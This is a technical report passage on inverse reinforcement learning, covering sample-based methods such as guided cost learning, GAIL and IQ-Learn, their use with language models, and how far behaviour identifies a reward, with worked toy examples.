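Dividing by q corrects for drawing some trajectories more often than others. The gradient for the network's weights θ is then the average of ∂r(τ)/∂θ over the demonstrations, minus a weighted average of ∂r(τ)/∂θ over the samples. Each sample's weight is proportional to exp(r(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ). The gradient still compares demonstrated with expected behaviour, but it estimates the expected behaviour from samples instead of a sweep over all states. The robot only has to carry out the movements. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because they appear in both the model and q and cancel.

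The estimate can be very poor if we choose q badly. A yard of 10 by 10 cells has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners. Suppose one route is dry and has a total reward of 0, while every other route has a total reward of −10. The true Z is then 1 + 48,619 × e^−10 ≈ 3.2. If we draw 1,000 routes uniformly, we miss the dry one 98 per cent of the time and estimate 2.2. If we draw it once, we estimate 51.

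The best choice is a q proportional to exp r(τ). Every ratio exp r(τ)/q(τ) then equals Z, so a single sample gives Z. But this q is the trajectory distribution of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, which we could not compute. Earlier sample-based methods instead used a fixed q, either uniform or concentrated near the demonstrations.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, instead trained the policy and the reward together. Their method repeats three steps:

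1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the new trajectories to the earlier ones.
2. Update the reward network with the gradient above.
3. Fit a local linear model of the dynamics to the new trajectories, and use it to improve the policy under the current reward, without letting the policy change too much at once.

As the policy improves, its samples move towards high-reward trajectories, which contribute most to Z. An entropy bonus keeps the samples spread out. Finn and colleagues tested the method on a simple simulated problem where they knew the true distribution of trajectories. The method recovered the right average path but no variation around it when they removed the entropy bonus, and it greatly overestimated the variation when they removed the importance weights.

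The samples must also include the demonstrations, at least when each update uses a small batch. Otherwise, the network can raise the reward of a demonstration without limit while the estimate of Z stays the same. Since the demonstrator's probability of producing each trajectory is unknown, Finn and colleagues used the density of a Gaussian distribution fitted to the demonstrations.

They added two penalties because a neural network can fit a few dozen demonstrations with very erratic rewards. The first applies to demonstrations and samples, and penalises changes in the slope of the reward over time:

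Σₜ [(rₜ₊₁ − rₜ) − (rₜ − rₜ₋₁)]²

Rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 along a trajectory have a penalty of 0, while 0, 3, 0, 3 has a penalty of 72. The second penalty encourages the reward to rise along each demonstration, on the assumption that the demonstrator is making progress towards a goal:

Σₜ max(0, rₜ₋₁ − rₜ − 1)²

As written, this formula penalises only drops of more than 1 per step. It suits tasks such as putting down a plate, but not driving laps of a ring road. The first penalty helped in all four simulated settings, and the second helped in three. Without the first, the robot failed to insert a peg into a hole.

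Finn and colleagues then had a PR2, a robot with seven-jointed arms, place a plate gently in a dish rack and pour almonds into a cup that it could locate only through its camera. People gave 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the arm themselves. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, also estimates Z from samples but does not adapt q. The pouring score is the share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup.

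| Task and reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: policy trained with the reward | Guided cost learning: new policy for the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, no hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Guided cost learning needed roughly 75 to 130 practice runs per task. Finn and colleagues had also tried writing a cost function for the plate task by hand, but the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

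The last column gives the best test of the reward itself. In the almond task, a policy trained from scratch on the finished reward did much worse than the policy that had developed alongside it. Finn and colleagues explain that the learned reward is accurate only near the trajectories sampled during training, and a new policy starts elsewhere, where the reward may be wrong. They suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward in such cases, which solves the robot's task but gives up on the aim of IRL. They also tried to learn a reward from camera pixels, but found the problem too underdetermined.

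### A discriminator that contains a reward

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces samples such as images, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a sample is real. The discriminator learns to tell real samples from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. If the real data have density p and the generator has density q, the best possible discriminator is D = p/(p + q).

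In IRL, the demonstrations are the real data and the policy is the generator. We can calculate the probability π(τ) that the policy assigns to a trajectory, so the discriminator only has to learn p. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, therefore gave it the form

D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ)), with f(τ) = r(τ) − log Z

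and trained log Z as an extra parameter. They proved that the best value of this parameter is guided cost learning's estimate, and that the discriminator's gradient for the reward is then the maximum entropy gradient. The policy's training signal also matches. It is the discriminator's log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(τ) − log π(τ). The first part is the reward minus a constant, and the average of the second is the policy's entropy. Guided cost learning is therefore a GAN with this special discriminator.

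The ten trips across the small yard show why the form matters. They took the dry route with frequency 0.8 and each muddy route with frequency 0.1. The table gives the best discriminator for three policies, first on the dry route and then on either muddy route.

| Policy's probability of each route | D | Log-odds | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33 | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.88, −1.20 | −0.22, −2.30 |
| 0.90, 0.05 | 0.47, 0.67 | −0.12, 0.69 | −0.22, −2.30 |
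| 0.80, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | −0.22, −2.30 |

The log-odds give the direction in which to change the policy. They are higher for mud in the second row only because the policy now avoids mud more than the demonstrator did. When the policy matches the demonstrator, they are zero everywhere. The function f is the same throughout, and is 2.08 higher for the dry route than for the muddy one.

### Imitation without a reward

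In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why one should learn a reward if the goal is only to copy behaviour. They studied what happens when IRL can choose any reward function and reinforcement learning then finds a policy for that reward. With no penalty on the reward, the resulting policy visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator does, with later visits discounted. Matching these visits is thus a constrained optimisation problem whose Lagrange multipliers are the rewards.

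Exact matching works poorly with limited data because the policy would avoid any state that happens not to appear in the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, instead minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. A discriminator with no special form estimates this divergence from state-action pairs. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, using the discriminator's output as the training signal.

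"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two methods that use linear rewards on nine simulated control tasks. GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching with a simple arm. GAIL needed about as much training in the simulator as reinforcement learning with the true reward.

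These results measure imitation and do not evaluate recovered rewards. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) notes that GAIL's discriminator outputs 0.5 for all states and actions at the optimum, as in the last row of the table. Before that point, its output depends on the current policy as well as the demonstrator. Users of GAIL therefore keep the policy and discard the discriminator.

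Fu and colleagues also reported what they believed was the first practical test of the special discriminator. It learned very poorly from whole trajectories because the estimates varied too much. For example, if f exceeds log π by 0.1 at every step of a 100-step trajectory, the ratio exp(f)/π for the whole trajectory is e^10, or about 22,000.

A discriminator for single steps, exp f(s,a)/(exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)), avoids this problem and imitates well. But its optimal f(s,a) is the log-probability that the demonstrator chooses a in s, so the network has then learned the demonstrator's policy in another form, tied to the environment of the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues developed adversarial IRL, which splits f into two parts, to get a reward that transfers better to other environments.

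### Alternating updates without a discriminator

"Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees" (2022) trains a reward network without a discriminator. Each iteration improves the policy by one step for the current reward, samples trajectories from that policy, and updates the network to raise the reward of the demonstrations relative to the samples. The policy doesn't need to be optimal before each reward update.

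This saves much computation, but the policy has to keep up with the reward. Suppose the mud reward in the small yard has already reached its best linear value of −1.34, while the policy still picks all three routes equally often. The samples cross one muddy cell on average, compared with 0.3 in the demonstrations, so the update wrongly lowers the mud reward further. Importance weights would prevent this error by weighting the three routes in proportion to 1, 0.26 and 0.07, which brings the mud count to 0.3, as in the demonstrations. Without the weights, the reward has to change slowly enough for the policy to catch up.

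GAIL and maximum causal entropy IRL are usually written as a min-max problem of finding the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best policy. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that this problem has the same solutions as maximum likelihood for any set of demonstrations when the dynamics are deterministic, but only with unlimited data when they are random.

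The difference comes from luck in the demonstrations. Suppose a demonstrator crosses an icy patch ten times, and all ten crossings succeed although only seven in ten normally would. The min-max method compares the recorded visits with the expected ones, so the extra arrivals raise the reward it infers for the far side. Maximum likelihood uses only the action the demonstrator chose in each state. However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that its objective is generally not convex when the dynamics are random, while the min-max objective is convex in the reward. The min-max method loses this advantage when the reward is a neural network. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main result, that the squared error in the learned parameters shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, holds only for linear rewards.

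### Reading the reward from a Q-function

Inverse soft-Q learning removes the separate reward network. We can rearrange the soft Bellman equation to get

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

The soft value V depends only on Q, so every Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward. A program can train a single network for Q, calculate the policy directly from it, and work out the reward at the end. Li and Burdick used a similar change of variables to avoid solving the MDP. The best-known version is IQ-Learn (Garg et al., 2021), which Kang (2026) discusses in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*.

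Substitute this reward into the min-max objective, and for one demonstrated trip it becomes

Σₜ γᵗ (Q(sₜ,aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)) − V(s₀)

The program should maximize this objective. Each −γV(sₜ₊₁) combines with the next step's Q-value, which reduces the objective to Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ). This is behavioural cloning with less weight on later steps. The reduction removes the adversarial game, but it also removes the dynamics, so the fit contains no information about what the actions lead to.

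A penalty on large rewards makes the method depend on the dynamics again, because each reward depends on the Q-values in two successive states. It also selects one of the many rewards that fit. In a random environment, though, the data usually include only one next state for each recorded action. Kang explains that a squared error calculated from one sampled next state is biased by the variance of that state's value. Suppose an action has a true reward of 0 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. With γ = 1, its Q-value is 5, so the single-sample rewards are 5 and −5. Their average is correctly 0, but their average square is 25 instead of 0. A squared penalty therefore biases the program against explaining behaviour by risky actions with very good and very bad outcomes.

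### Classification followed by regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the same fact that reduced the previous objective to behavior cloning. If we set r(s,a) = log π(a|s), the soft value of every state is zero because the action probabilities sum to 1, so π is the soft-optimal policy for this reward. Any classifier that predicts the demonstrator's next action therefore gives a reward that fits the demonstrations.

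In the small yard, the demonstrator goes up from the start with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and goes either way from the middle mud with probability 0.5. Using the logarithms of these probabilities (−0.22, −1.61 and −0.69) as the reward reproduces the trips perfectly, but it penalises the move up out of the mud, which doesn't sensibly describe anyone's preferences.

The paper's method, GenPQR, converts the log-probabilities into a more meaningful reward with the help of an assumption from the user. The user specifies a reference policy μ and its average reward g(s) in every state. A common choice is that some default action has a reward of 0. The method then has three steps:

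1. Train a classifier to estimate log π(a|s).
2. Estimate the Q-function of the policy μ for the reward log π(a|s) − g(s), by repeated regression on the recorded transitions.
3. Set r(s,a) to Q(s,a), minus the average of Q(s,·) under μ, plus g(s).

Assume there is no discounting, and that the reward is 0 for going up in the yard and for any move where the robot has no choice. At the start, the Q-value of going up is −0.22, and the Q-value of going right is −1.61 − 0.69 = −2.30. The reward for entering the middle mud is therefore −2.30 + 0.22 = −2.08. The same calculation gives 0 for then entering the right-hand mud. The overfitted network found these same rewards when a bin was beside the right-hand muddy cell, so the reduction simplifies the computation but does not lessen overfitting.

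The second step only evaluates a fixed policy, so GenPQR never has to search for an optimal one or sample new behaviour. The paper compared it with DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method, on a synthetic problem with deterministic dynamics where one action, the default, always had a reward of 0. Part of DeepPQR's training uses only the recorded uses of the default action. With 200 trajectories in which that action was rare, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories in which it was more common, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. Both methods used the correct assumption about the default action, which a user with real data may not have.

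The method still handles rare actions poorly because it depends on the logarithms of action probabilities. Estimating a probability of 0.01 as 0.001 changes its logarithm by 2.3, while the same absolute error in a probability of 0.5 changes its logarithm by only 0.02. The paper's error bound therefore grows when the demonstrator is nearly deterministic.

The conversion is unnecessary for comparing policies under the same dynamics and discount factor as in the demonstrations. In the yard, always taking the dry route is worth −0.22 under the log-probabilities, and always taking the route through both muddy cells is worth −2.30. The converted rewards give 0 and −2.08, so the difference is still 2.08. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this property to estimate how much better one policy is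 than another by the demonstrator's standards. Their estimators also correct for errors in the fitted policy and dynamics, and provide confidence intervals, which flexible IRL methods generally lack. Predicting the effect of new dynamics still requires the right assumption about g.

### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the corresponding MDP, the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and a demonstration is a text that a person wrote. The dynamics are known and deterministic, because choosing a token appends it to the text. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens, so computing Z by summing over them is again infeasible.

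The sampling methods apply directly to language models. A reward network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The language model generates its own answers to the prompts that humans answered, and training raises the scores of the human answers relative to these samples. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus then updates the language model to generate higher-scoring answers, and the cycle repeats.

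Ordinary fine-tuning on human text is behavioural cloning, since it maximises the probability of each recorded token given the text before it. Because the dynamics are deterministic, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result applies exactly. If the reward can be any function of the text and the next token, IRL without a penalty has the same solution as fine-tuning, and the log-probability of each token is a reward that explains the text.

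Suppose 60 per cent of people answer a question with "Yes." and 40 per cent with "Yes, of course." The log-probabilities give a reward of −0.51 for the full stop after "Yes", −0.92 for the comma, and 0 for every other token. We can tell from these rewards which answer is more common, but not whether either is correct, or whether people choose the short one because they prefer it or because it is quicker to type.

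Inverse soft-Q learning can treat the language model's logits, the numbers it assigns to possible tokens before calculating probabilities, as Q-values. Suppose the only possible next tokens after "Yes" are a full stop with a logit of 1.5 and a comma with a logit of 1.1. Their probabilities are about 0.6 and 0.4. The full stop ends the text, so its reward is 1.5. Adding 5 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the reward of the full stop to 6.5 and lowers the reward of "Yes" by 5. Fine-tuning does not favour either version, so a reward calculated from the logits partly reflects arbitrary choices made in training.

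The case for IRL here is stronger if the goal is better text. Fine-tuning trains the model only on what people wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of making the text unlike the training data, this happens in 87 per cent of 200-token texts. IRL trains on complete answers from the model, so it can penalise such failures. Finn, Christiano and colleagues give a second argument, for models too small to represent all the variety in human text. Maximum likelihood makes such a model spread its probability over everything people write, so it also gives some probability to nonsense that falls between the kinds of text people write. Training against a more flexible reward encourages the model to produce fewer kinds of text but to write them well.

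In an early experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a sequence generator with a discriminator's output as the reward. Good performance depended on first training the generator by maximum likelihood. The discriminator had no special form, so, as with GAIL, it would have given the same output for every sequence if the generator had been perfectly trained.

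## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward

Each training method so far returns one reward, although many others fit the same demonstrations. More data rules out some of these alternatives but not all. To see which ones remain, suppose we could watch a demonstrator for ever in an environment where every state keeps recurring. The proportion of visits to a state on which the demonstrator takes a given action would converge to the policy's exact probability for that action. We could learn the dynamics in the same way, by counting where each action leads. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) therefore separates the statistical problem of estimating the policy, which is the only part that more data helps with, from the problem of inferring a reward from a policy we already know perfectly.

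The question of what behaviour can reveal about a reward is older than IRL. Cao and colleagues trace it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can infer the coefficients of a quadratic cost by watching an optimal controller.

A world with two states, A and B, is enough to show most of the difficulties. The reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, and the discount factor is 0.5. Action 1 stays in the current state, and action 2 moves to the other.

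### An optimal demonstrator

An optimal agent goes to B and stays there. The value of B is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and the value of A is 0.5 × 2 = 1. An observer who knows the dynamics and the discount factor, but not the reward, can infer very little about the reward from this behaviour.

Ng and Russell recognised this problem when they introduced IRL. Like the zero reward in the yard, a constant reward c explains any behaviour, because every policy earns c/(1 − γ), which is 2c when γ = 1/2. Behaviour also doesn't reveal the scale of the reward. The depot's reward, for example, could have been 3 or 300.

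We can exclude the constant reward by assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. An action that the demonstrator never takes must then be worse than the others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this assumption and work out exactly which rewards remain. We can write their result as

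r(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − d(s,a)

Here v is any function of the state. The loss d(s,a) is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and can be any positive number for the others. For each choice of v and d, v is the optimal value function of the resulting reward, and d(s,a) is the value lost by taking a instead of the best action.

The two-state world has four unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The formula also has four free numbers: v(A), v(B), the loss from staying in A and the loss from leaving B. The behaviour requires only that the two losses are positive.

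Some rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour are useless. Cao and colleagues mention one that gives a positive bonus for the demonstrator's action in each state and nothing for any other action. They allow any positive bonus, but a reward with very uneven bonuses may not fit the behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator always stays in its current state, and the bonus for staying is 1 in state A and 100 in state B. An agent in A would then do better to move to B.

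Recorded trips contain even less information than the full policy, because an optimal demonstrator never enters some states. In the yard, an optimal robot always takes the dry top row. Suppose the middle muddy cell, which the robot must cross first, had a reward of −10 and the right-hand one had a reward of +10. Going through both would add −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1 compared with dry ground, so the robot would still avoid them.

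### Potential shaping

The function v in the formula above comes from a change to the reward that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r with

r′ = r + v(s) − γv(s′)

This is potential shaping. Many papers write the added term as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so their potential Φ is −v.

To see that shaping preserves the optimal policy, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

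(v(s₀) − γv(s₁)) + γ(v(s₁) − γv(s₂)) + γ²(v(s₂) − γv(s₃)) + … = v(s₀)

Every term after v(s₀) cancels because it appears once with each sign. If we stop after t steps, one term of size γᵗv(sₜ) remains, and it shrinks to zero as t grows. All trajectories from s₀ therefore gain the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that ends, such as the trip to the depot, v must be zero in the final state.

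Shaping also preserves the soft-optimal policy. Kang proves this by showing that if Q solves the soft Bellman equations for r, then Q + v solves them for the shaped reward r′. Adding v(s) to the Q-value of every action in a state raises the log-sum-exp, and therefore the soft value V(s), by v(s). In the equation for Q, the extra γE[v(s′)] from the next state's value then cancels the −γE[v(s′)] in r′. The policy, exp(Q − V), is unchanged because Q and V both rise by v(s).

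The table gives the rewards in the two-state world before and after shaping with v(A) = 0 and v(B) = −2, along with the ordinary Q-values.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Q-value, true reward | Q-value, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, action 1 (stay) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, action 2 (move) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, action 1 (stay) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, action 2 (move) | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

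With either reward, the action that leads to B is better by 0.5 in both states, but the rewards describe different motives. Under the true reward, the agent benefits for as long as it stays in B, while under the shaped reward it gains only when it enters B and loses the same amount when it leaves.

Now suppose the two actions swap effects, so that action 1 moves and action 2 stays. Under the true reward, the agent should still go to B, which now requires action 1. The shaped reward, however, gives 1 for action 2 in A, which now keeps the agent there. Staying in A for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 under the shaped reward, while moving to B and coming straight back is worth 0.5. An agent using the shaped reward therefore stays in A, or moves there if it starts in B. From either starting state, it gets 1 less true reward than it could have, although the shaped reward explained the demonstrator's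 behaviour perfectly before the swap.

This failure depends on how we recorded the shaped reward. We assigned the extra reward to action 2 in A because that action led to B. If we had assigned it to the transition from A to B, it would still apply to that transition after the swap, and the agent would go to B.

### A soft-optimal demonstrator

A demonstrator who makes mistakes provides more information, because large mistakes are rarer than small ones. In the two-state world, a soft-optimal agent with the true reward chooses the action that leads to B with probability e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5) = 0.62 in both states. An observer can calculate from this probability that the other action is worse by exactly 0.5.

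Cao and colleagues prove how much ambiguity remains. They give the agent's entropy a weight λ, which changes the soft value and the policy to

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The equations earlier in the report had λ = 1. A larger λ makes the agent more random, and as λ approaches zero the agent becomes optimal.

Now fix the dynamics, a discount factor below 1, the weight λ, and a policy π that gives every action a positive probability. The theorem states that for any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward whose soft-optimal policy is π and whose soft value function is v:

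f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

At most one such reward exists, because taking the logarithm of the policy equation gives λ log π(a|s) = f(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s), which we can solve for f.

It remains to show that the reward f really does have v as its value function. Let V be its actual value function, and write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Substituting f into the soft Bellman equations gives

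exp g(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)])

The right-hand side is a weighted average. Each exponent lies between γ times the smallest value of g and γ times the largest, so g(s) must lie in that range in every state. The smallest value of g is therefore at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative, and the largest is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. Hence g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the policy equation returns π.

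By the theorem, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left in the reward once we know a soft-optimal policy. Setting v to zero gives the log-probability reward that the classification method starts from, and every other compatible reward is a shaped version of it. Kang points out that the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved essentially the same result in 2002 for their own models of choice.

The formula is the same as for an optimal demonstrator, except that −λ log π(a|s) replaces the loss d(s,a). Optimal behaviour shows only which losses are zero, while soft-optimal behaviour determines the size of every loss, but neither gives any information about v.

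We can count how much of the reward a policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. On the objectworld grid, with 1,024 cells and five actions, even a perfectly known policy supplies only 4,096 independent numbers for 5,120 unknowns.

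One of the n free numbers is harmless, because a constant v only adds a constant to the reward. The others can change what the reward seems to mean. These three rewards all give the 62 per cent policy in the two-state world:

| Value function: v(A), v(B) | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95, 2.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.95, 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.97 |

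The top row shows the true reward, the middle row the shaped reward, and the bottom row the log-probabilities. After the actions swap effects, an agent that uses the log-probabilities as its reward also goes to A, because they reward it for repeating the demonstrator's old actions.

The same count explains why the classification method needed so many assumptions in the yard. Before it reaches the depot, the robot can be in five cells and has seven possible moves. Only two of the cells offer a choice, so the trips give two independent probabilities, and five of the seven rewards remain free. The method assumed that five rewards were zero, those for going up in the two cells with a choice and those for the three forced moves. With different assumptions, the same trips would have given different rewards.

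The scale of the reward is no longer ambiguous, but only because we assumed we know λ. If B's reward were 10 and λ were 1, the agent would choose B with probability 0.993 instead of 0.62. But if λ were also 10, the probability would be 0.62 again. Behaviour therefore determines the reward divided by λ, up to shaping, so a careful person with weak preferences can behave the same way as a careless person with strong ones.

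### Which data are enough for which use

Ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results. Skalse and colleagues give a general test for this. They treat a kind of data as a function from a reward to what an observer would see with unlimited data. If two rewards give the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. A use of the reward, such as computing the best policy, is also a function of the reward. The data is sufficient for that use if any two rewards that give the same data also give the same result.

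For example, the true and shaped rewards in the original two-state world give the same soft-optimal policy and the same best policy, so the demonstrations are sufficient for planning there. After the swap, the two rewards give different best policies, so the demonstrations are no longer sufficient.

Skalse and colleagues apply the test to three models of the demonstrator: optimal policies, soft-optimal policies (which they call maximum causal entropy policies) and Boltzmann-rational policies. The Boltzmann-rational policies follow the hard-maximum model that Choi and Kim used. Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state, which creates a further kind of ambiguity.

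Suppose moving right on ice succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and neither success nor failure carries any reward. Changing the reward to 3 for success and −7 for failure leaves the average at zero, since 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0. The agent has to choose before it knows the outcome, so its behaviour depends only on the average. Skalse and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution, because it redistributes an action's reward among the possible next states.

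| Known with unlimited data | What can still vary |
|---|---|
| Q-function, ordinary or soft | Redistribution among next states |
| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| Trajectories from either of those policies | The same, and the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach |
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Redistribution, potential shaping, scale, and the size of each loss |

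The soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models leave the reward equally ambiguous, but the same behaviour can imply different rewards under each. For example, if the yard has no discounting and each muddy cell has a reward of −0.1, the best route is the dry one, which starts by going up. The other two routes both start by going right, so a soft-optimal robot goes right 63 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that going right is better, and would have to infer that the robot likes mud.

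*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when the assumed model is wrong in this way. The soft-optimal model still ranks policies correctly if the observer has the wrong value of λ, because this error only rescales the reward, but no other error in the model is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. The same is true of Boltzmann rationality and its randomness parameter. If we only need the best policy, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any demonstrator that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The soft-optimal robot in the yard does not meet this condition. The model of an optimal demonstrator is not robust to any error.

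These findings matter more in practice than the ambiguity itself, because no real person follows any of the three models exactly. The inferred reward can still be good when a guarantee fails, though. Levine and colleagues' test with a human driver gave good results despite whatever errors the soft-optimal model contained.

If the model is right and the environment stays the same, the remaining ambiguity does little harm. Skalse and Abate show that all the rewards compatible with a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy rank policies in the same order. Rewards compatible with an optimal policy agree only on which policies are best. For example, if an optimal demonstrator always picks the first of three dishes, we can't tell which of the other two it prefers. This doesn't matter if the planner finds the best policy, but Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often fails to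 find it, and then the ranking of the other policies matters.

The framework also covers data other than demonstrations. Suppose people compare short pieces of behaviour and choose a piece with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. With enough comparisons, we can determine the reward of every possible transition. If people prefer a single step to no step 73 per cent of the time, that step has a reward of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Comparisons of complete trajectories from the starting states are less informative, because shaping the reward by any v that is equal in all those states leaves the comparisons unchanged.

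Comparisons without mistakes are less informative than noisy ones. If everyone always prefers the better option, we learn the order of the rewards but not the distances between them. A soft-optimal demonstrator is more informative than an optimal one for the same reason. Both inferences depend equally on people making mistakes in the way the model assumes.

### Using the reward in a changed environment

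People often learn a reward to use it in a new environment, such as a yard after rain or a country with a new car tax, and here the ambiguity can be severe. Skalse and Abate prove that after even a tiny change in the dynamics, a reward learned from any of the three kinds of policy is not guaranteed to have the right best policies. For every true reward, the compatible rewards disagree about the changed environment by as much as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows.

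On the ice, for example, if the chance of success rises from 70 to 71 per cent, the average of the redistributed rewards, 3 and −7, rises from 0 to 0.1. Rewards of 3,000 and −7,000 also fit the original behaviour perfectly, but the same change raises their average from 0 to 100. By choosing large enough numbers, we can make a move look as good or as bad as we like after a very small change in the dynamics.

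We can prevent redistribution by requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action, so that success and failure have the same reward. But potential shaping is still possible, and as we saw with the swapped actions, it can also lead to the wrong behaviour.

A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem if the agent's actions affect the next state. If we shape the reward in the two-state world with v(B) = −10 instead of −2, the agent receives 5 for moving from A to B, −4 for staying in B and −9 for leaving B. With a discount factor of 0.5, it still goes to B and stays there. With 0.9, it would receive −4 at every step it stayed in B, or a discounted total of 5 − 0.9 × 9 = −3.1 by going there and coming straight back. It therefore stays in A, although the true reward still favours B. If the potential is larger in magnitude, a smaller change in the discount factor has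 the same effect.

These are worst cases. An IRL method returns one of the compatible rewards, and few methods would return 3,000 and −7,000 without a reason. GPIRL, for instance, did well on new objectworld maps. But data from one environment cannot distinguish a sensible compatible reward from an absurd one, so the result depends on the form of the reward and on any penalties or priors in the method. Demonstrations from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity.

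### Demonstrators with a deadline

Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged partly because the agent's task never ends, or ends in a state where v is zero. If the agent instead stops after T decisions, wherever it is, the added rewards along a trajectory total

v(s₀) − γᵀv(s_T)

This total depends on the final state, so shaping can change the agent's choices. In 2021, Kim and colleagues used the effect of a deadline to show that a reward can be identifiable up to a constant when the dynamics are deterministic and nothing follows the last decision. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random dynamics and to any known reward for the final state.

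Suppose a soft-optimal agent starts in A in the two-state world, makes two decisions and then stops, with no reward for its final state. At the last decision, staying and moving give the same true reward, so the agent chooses each half the time. Under the shaped reward with v(B) = −2, moving from A to B would give a reward of 1, so the agent would choose B 73 per cent of the time. The last decision therefore distinguishes two rewards that would produce the same behaviour without a deadline.

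We can use the three observed probabilities to recover all four rewards, up to a constant, in the same way. The probabilities at the last decision give the difference between the two actions' rewards in each state, which is zero in both A and B. At the first decision, the agent chooses B 62 per cent of the time, so choosing B must be worth 0.5 more to it than choosing A. This extra value comes from the reward at the last decision, which the discount factor halves, so B's reward must be 1 higher than A's.

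Cao and colleagues give two conditions under which this works in general. The agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps. It must also be able to vary how much discounted time it spends in each state, in as many independent ways as there are states. With two decisions from A, the agent can spend 1.5 units of discounted time in A and none in B, or 1 unit in A and 0.5 in B. Neither pair is a multiple of the other, so the second condition holds. If every action moved the agent to the other state, its choices would not affect how much time it spent in each state, so they would contain no information about which state it prefers.

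With deterministic dynamics, it is enough that the agent can stay put in the starting state and has at least one more decision than it needs to reach the farthest state. If it cannot stay put, it is enough for the starting state to have two loops whose lengths share no common factor, given enough decisions. In Cao and colleagues' example, the agent can go from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The loops through A have two and three steps, and seven decisions are enough. With random dynamics, the same horizons are enough if the number of independent actions in each state equals the number of possible next states.

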